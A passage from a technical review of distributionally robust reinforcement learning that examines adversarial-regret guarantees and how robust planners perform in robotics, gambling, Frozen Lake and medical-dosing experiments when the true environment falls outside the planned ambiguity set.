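Kurtz and van Parys propose to compare a decision with the best robust decision at every radius, so that the planner needs neither a target nor a single radius. Let $\underline V^\pi(\rho)$ be the worst value of a policy over all models within distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. In terms of value instead of cost, their "adversarial regret" is

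$$A(\pi,\rho)=\max_{\pi'}\underline V^{\pi'}(\rho)-\underline V^{\pi}(\rho).$$

The method finds the policy with the smallest $\alpha$ for which $A(\pi,\rho)\le\alpha\,\phi(\rho)$ at every radius considered. The planner chooses the function $\phi$, which sets how much regret is tolerable at each radius. If the truth turns out to be at distance $\rho$, the policy earns at least

$$\max_{\pi'}\underline V^{\pi'}(\rho)-\alpha\,\phi(\rho).$$

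With $\phi=1$, the guarantee is within a constant $\alpha$ of the one a robust planner could have given had it known $\rho$ in advance. For problems stated in costs, setting $\phi$ equal to the best worst-case cost makes the guarantee relative. Kurtz and van Parys do not claim that $\alpha$ will be small. If no single decision does nearly as well as the best at every radius, the method returns a large $\alpha$, from which the planner can learn that no such decision exists.

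In practice, Kurtz and van Parys check a grid of radii. If the best achievable worst-case value falls by at most $\ell$ per unit increase in radius, and $\phi$ is constant, a grid with spacing $h$ leaves an error of at most $\ell h$. For a decision process at $\gamma=0.99$, $\ell$ is at most 9,900, so a spacing of 0.0001 keeps the error below 1. Finding the policy is difficult because the robust one-step equation gives the best policy for one radius, but not a policy that satisfies a constraint at all of them. Kurtz and van Parys leave multi-stage problems to future work.

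Their experiments use a knapsack problem with 50 items, in which the buyer must reach a required total weight at the lowest cost and the item costs are uncertain. Each dataset contains 5,000 cost vectors, with 4,000 used for training. When costs were normally distributed, the robust solutions with a good balance between average and worst-case performance came from very small ambiguity sets. Those sets contained no training or test cases, so the solutions' formal guarantees never applied.

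The new method gives tighter guarantees than satisficing or robust optimization over nearly the whole range of test cases. For most settings of $\phi$, it also balances average and worst-case cost better. Part of its advantage over satisficing comes from the choice of distance. The experiment measures distance by a squared quantity, so worst-case cost grows like a square root. The new guarantee follows this curve, while satisficing's straight-line guarantee must be far above it in places to stay above it everywhere. The results are more mixed with heavy-tailed costs, where settings that tolerate more regret at large radii have the best average costs but worse extreme costs than most of the alternatives.

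In the machine example, with fixed modes and $\phi=1$, the method picks safe mode without needing a target when only run mode is in doubt. Safe mode's worst-case value falls at most 10 short of the best available, at radius zero, while run mode's falls 39.8 short at a radius of 0.01 and 89 short at a radius of 1. If the distance allows a wreck equally in both modes, run mode has the best worst-case value at every radius, so its regret is zero. The method then picks run mode with $\alpha=0$, the best possible score, even if the only real danger is in that mode. Avoiding this requires information about the individual actions, such as separate error limits for each mode, or a halt state or mentor for the unfamiliar one.

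## Experiments that move the environment past the range planned for

Controllers for simulated robots are usually neural networks, and researchers don't compute a lower bound on the return these controllers will achieve. Instead, they train a controller in one environment or a range of environments, then change a mass, a length, the friction or the noise and measure the return.

The theory suggests that if the system can recover from an error, the return should decline gently as the error grows. If a fall ends the episode, the return should decline more steeply, because the robot loses all the reward it would still have earned.

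### Adding robustness after training

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with a controller that has learned a model of the single simulated environment it trained in. They leave the controller unchanged and add a planner at deployment. The planner simulates several steps ahead in the learned model, moves each predicted next state towards lower value within a ball of fixed radius, and picks the action that does best despite these changes. The ball corresponds to a Wasserstein-type ambiguity set around the learned model.

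The experiments use two robots. Hopper is a single leg that must hop forward, and its episode ends when it falls. Reacher is an arm that moves its tip to a target. The tests change Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and gear ratio. The baselines are the original controller and the same planner without adversarial shifts. In every test, the robust planner loses less return than the original controller as the change grows. In Reacher, the planner without adversarial shifts gives a good part of this benefit.

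Herremans and colleagues plot these returns but do not list the values, and they set the radius by trial and error. The radius limits how far a predicted state can move, whereas the tests change masses and gear ratios, so the curves do not show where the true model leaves the set. In Hopper, robustness is about the same for radii from 0.045 to 0.075 but declines at 0.12. The planner also needs a rule, taken from MOReL, that stops the simulation where several learned models disagree. Without this rule, the planner does worse in Reacher than the original controller.

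### Wrong probabilities in small games

Games with known probabilities let researchers measure how far the test environment is from the one planned for. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) add ambiguity sets to tree search, the method behind programs that play Go. In one test, a gambler starts with 5 units, bets any amount at each turn and tries to reach 10. The researchers plan for a winning probability of 0.6 with Wasserstein sets of radius 0.1 to 0.9, then play at probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8.

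If any two different amounts of money count as one unit apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation. A true winning probability of 0.2 is then 0.4 away from the planned one, outside the two smallest sets and inside the others. The results fit this reading. With radii of 0.1 and 0.3, the player does best when the odds are as good as planned or better, but the success rate drops significantly when they are worse. Radii of 0.7 and 0.9 give steadier results. If distance is measured in money, however, a bet of 5 units has outcomes 10 units apart, so an error of 0.1 in the winning probability puts the true model outside every set.

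Dam and colleagues explain the ordinary planner's failures by its habit of betting everything at once, and credit the robust planners with smaller bets in sequence. The arithmetic of the game contradicts this. A single bet of all 5 units wins with probability $p$. A series of one-unit bets reaches 10 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\big((1-p)/p\big)^5},$$

which is 0.88 at $p=0.6$ but only 0.12 at $p=0.4$. When the odds are worse than even, the single bet is the best possible strategy, and the small bets fail badly because they expose the player to the bad odds many times. A small error in each step does more damage over a longer sequence, as in the simulation lemma.

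In Frozen Lake, another of their tests, a player crosses a grid of 16 squares, some of which are holes that end the episode. With some probability the player slips and moves in a random direction. The table gives success rates in per cent for the ordinary planner and the one with a Wasserstein set.

| Planned slip | Planner | Actual slip 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
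| 0 | ordinary | 100 | 85 | 71 | 60 | 34 |
| 0 | robust | 100 | 86 | 72 | 58 | 45 |
| 0.1 | ordinary | 65 | 52 | 41 | 32 | 21 |
| 0.1 | robust | 97 | 84 | 68 | 55 | 38 |
| 0.5 | ordinary | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | robust | 28 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 10 |

Success declines steadily along each row. But these figures provide little evidence about performance outside an ambiguity set. Changing the slip probability by 0.5 moves at most 0.5 of the probability in any row of the transition matrix, so a total variation ball of the radius used, 0.5, would contain every test model.

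The table also shows that the planners search poorly when their model includes slips. At an actual slip probability of 0.5, planning for no slips succeeds 34 to 45 per cent of the time, while planning for the correct probability succeeds 3 to 10 per cent of the time. A planner that found the best policy for its model would do at least as well with the correct model as with a wrong one. Some success rates are also too high for the game as described, because every route on the standard map passes next to holes often enough that at least one run in ten should fail at a slip probability of 0.1.

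*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) uses a smaller problem with three steps and five states. The ordinary policy's return drops drastically as the perturbation grows, but the robust policies don't all outperform it until the perturbation exceeds 0.6.

### Benchmarks with many robots and disturbances

The broadest comparison so far is by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*. They train 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, then freeze the policies and test them under 220 disturbances. They scale scores so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns. Both groups score lower as the disturbances become more severe. Robust methods score higher on average at all four levels of severity, but their lead narrows from 10.3 points at the mildest level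 to 5.1 at the most severe. When several disturbances act together, the strongest robust methods fall below half of their undisturbed scores.

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The performance of standard algorithms degrades quickly, and it degrades more when the noise appears only after training than when it is also present during training.

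Studies of single methods report larger advantages. In *DR-SAC* (2025), a robust version of a standard algorithm earns 35 per cent more reward than the original when a pendulum's length changes by 20 per cent. In another task, its reward is 240 after a 20 per cent change, while every competitor's falls below 180. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests a method that learns from fixed data, some of it from a robot with different dynamics. Under mild changes to how the joints move, its score falls 19.3 per cent, from 67.4 to 54.4, while the scores of two comparison methods fall by more than half. Under the largest adversarial disturbance of the next state, its score falls by 37.9 per cent and theirs by 73.6 and 84.0 per cent.

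### Tests against a stated set

EPOpt (Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2016) trained policies on the worst-performing part of an ensemble of simulated models. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) specified its set of models explicitly. In the pendulum swing-up task, the set contained lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, and the tests used 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 metres. The learner acted only in the 1.0-metre model, but each update used the worst of the next states predicted by the three models. The robust policies outperformed the ordinary ones on unseen test values in all nine tasks. In the two tasks where the ordinary learner was also given three times as much training, it still performed worse than the robust one.

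They also kept the test lengths fixed and changed the ambiguity set. Replacing the set's 1.2-metre pendulum with one of 1.3 or 1.4 metres brought the set closer to the test lengths, and returns rose. This is consistent with a lower bound on return that depends on the distance to the nearest model in the set, but total variation cannot measure that distance here. Because the simulator is deterministic, the TV distance is 1 whether the lengths differ by 10 or 30 centimetres. Wasserstein distance does decrease as the lengths get closer.

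Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, come closer to the theory by using formal ambiguity sets and known kernels. They study two problems. In the first, the policy decides when to repair a deteriorating machine, which can always return to work. In the second, it chooses drug doses for a patient who may die, and death is an absorbing state with no reward. The ambiguity sets limit both the deviation of each transition probability and the total deviation in each state. The test draws 10,000 kernels at random from a larger ball that limits only the deviation of each probability, so most draws probably lie outside the set. With a limit of 0.09 per probability and returns scaled so that the best nominal policy earns 100, the robust policies perform as follows. The last row is derived from the confidence intervals reported for the means.

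| | Machine repair | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Return in the nominal model | 97.8 | 89.6 |
| Robust value | 86.6 | 38.7 |
| Mean return over the random kernels | 95.8 | 64.9 |
| Standard deviation of the return | 0.9 | 7.7 |

Both means are well above the robust values, as expected when errors are random and partly cancel. But the machine's policy returns 2 per cent less on average than it does in the nominal model, and the patient's returns 27 per cent less.

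### Do falls make the curves steeper?

That last comparison is the best evidence that permanent failure makes a policy more sensitive, but the two problems also have different discount factors. The machine's is 0.8 and the patient's is 0.95, which give effective horizons of 5 and 20 steps. If the relative loss grew in proportion to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the difference in horizon alone would make the patient's loss 4.75 times as large as the machine's. It is 8 to 13 times as large across the three sizes of deviation and two types of set that Goyal and Grand-Clement test. Permanent failure may explain the rest, but so may other differences between the problems.

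The robot experiments do not separate recoverable from permanent failures either. Herremans and colleagues test one robot that can fall and one that cannot, but they change different parameters in each, so the slopes are not comparable. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, delays reduce a walking robot's score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. Moving the goal lowers the score on a manipulation task by about a quarter. A larger loss for the robot that can fall is expected, but the disturbances again differ. HalfCheetah does not fit any simple rule, because its return drops quickly under noise even though its episodes continue after a fall.

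Frozen Lake, in contrast, has absorbing holes, but performance declines steadily. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a sudden jump only for undiscounted objectives over unlimited time. In a short episode, a slightly higher chance of slipping causes only slightly more falls. Performance can also drop suddenly for reasons unrelated to absorbing states, for example when a robot becomes too heavy for its motors to lift.

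Averaging can hide such drops. Suppose five trained controllers each earn full return up to a certain torso mass and nothing above it, with these limits at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent above the nominal mass. The average then falls by a fifth of full return at each limit, so the decline looks gradual although every controller fails suddenly. Isolating the effect of making falls permanent would require running the same robot through the same changes twice, once ending the episode at a fall and once setting the robot back on its feet. The paired tasks of Shaik and Venkataraman come close, but their robots train with the hazard present.

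### What parameter sweeps leave out

The size of a physical change is a poor guide to how much it affects performance. Chen and colleagues test a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Blurring changes the images by 13 per cent and reduces performance to a third, while changing the brightness alters the same images seven times as much and barely reduces performance. The cause of a disturbance also matters. When Gu and colleagues let a language model choose the errors in a robot's observations, the robot's performance fell more than under random errors from the same range.

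In many experiments, the training range also differs from the formal set. The learner in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) guards against models in a divergence ball around its nominal model, but the tests change the length of a pole and the force on a cart. Roy and colleagues' random jumps and the corrupted river-swim kernels are easier to locate relative to a formal set, because they change the transition probabilities directly. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) points out that researchers often choose the size of a set by experiment, without knowing what loss of performance it represents. It proposes choosing a tolerable loss first, then finding the largest set of observation errors that keeps the loss within that limit. A similar method for transition errors would give sweeps a meaningful scale.

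Most studies report average returns. *UACER* (2025) averages over a range of masses and frictions, and *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines robustness as the average return under unseen disturbances. A failure that ruins one episode in a hundred lowers the average by about 1 per cent, and about four in five tests of 20 episodes would not include it. A policy can also score well while breaking a safety limit in every episode. In one drawer-opening task from the *RobustRLlib* benchmark, two methods both reach 99.6 per cent performance, but one stays within the safety limit on joint movement in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none. *UACER* also includes a harder test, in which a new adversary trains against the finished policy. This test can reveal weaknesses that an average over fixed settings would miss, but only among the disturbances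 available to the adversary.

Very few experiments add a kind of transition that training lacked. A hopping robot falls many times while it learns, so a heavier torso only makes a familiar failure more likely. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) separates conditions seen in training from conditions outside it, in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. The cross-domain study goes further by changing the robot's body shape, which never varied in its source data. Its method adapts less well to this change than to the familiar one, and the two comparison methods lose 62.4 and 78.9 per cent. Even there, the designers of the test knew what they were changing. None of these experiments includes a permanent failure, like the wreck, that the learner has never met and that its ambiguity set rules out.
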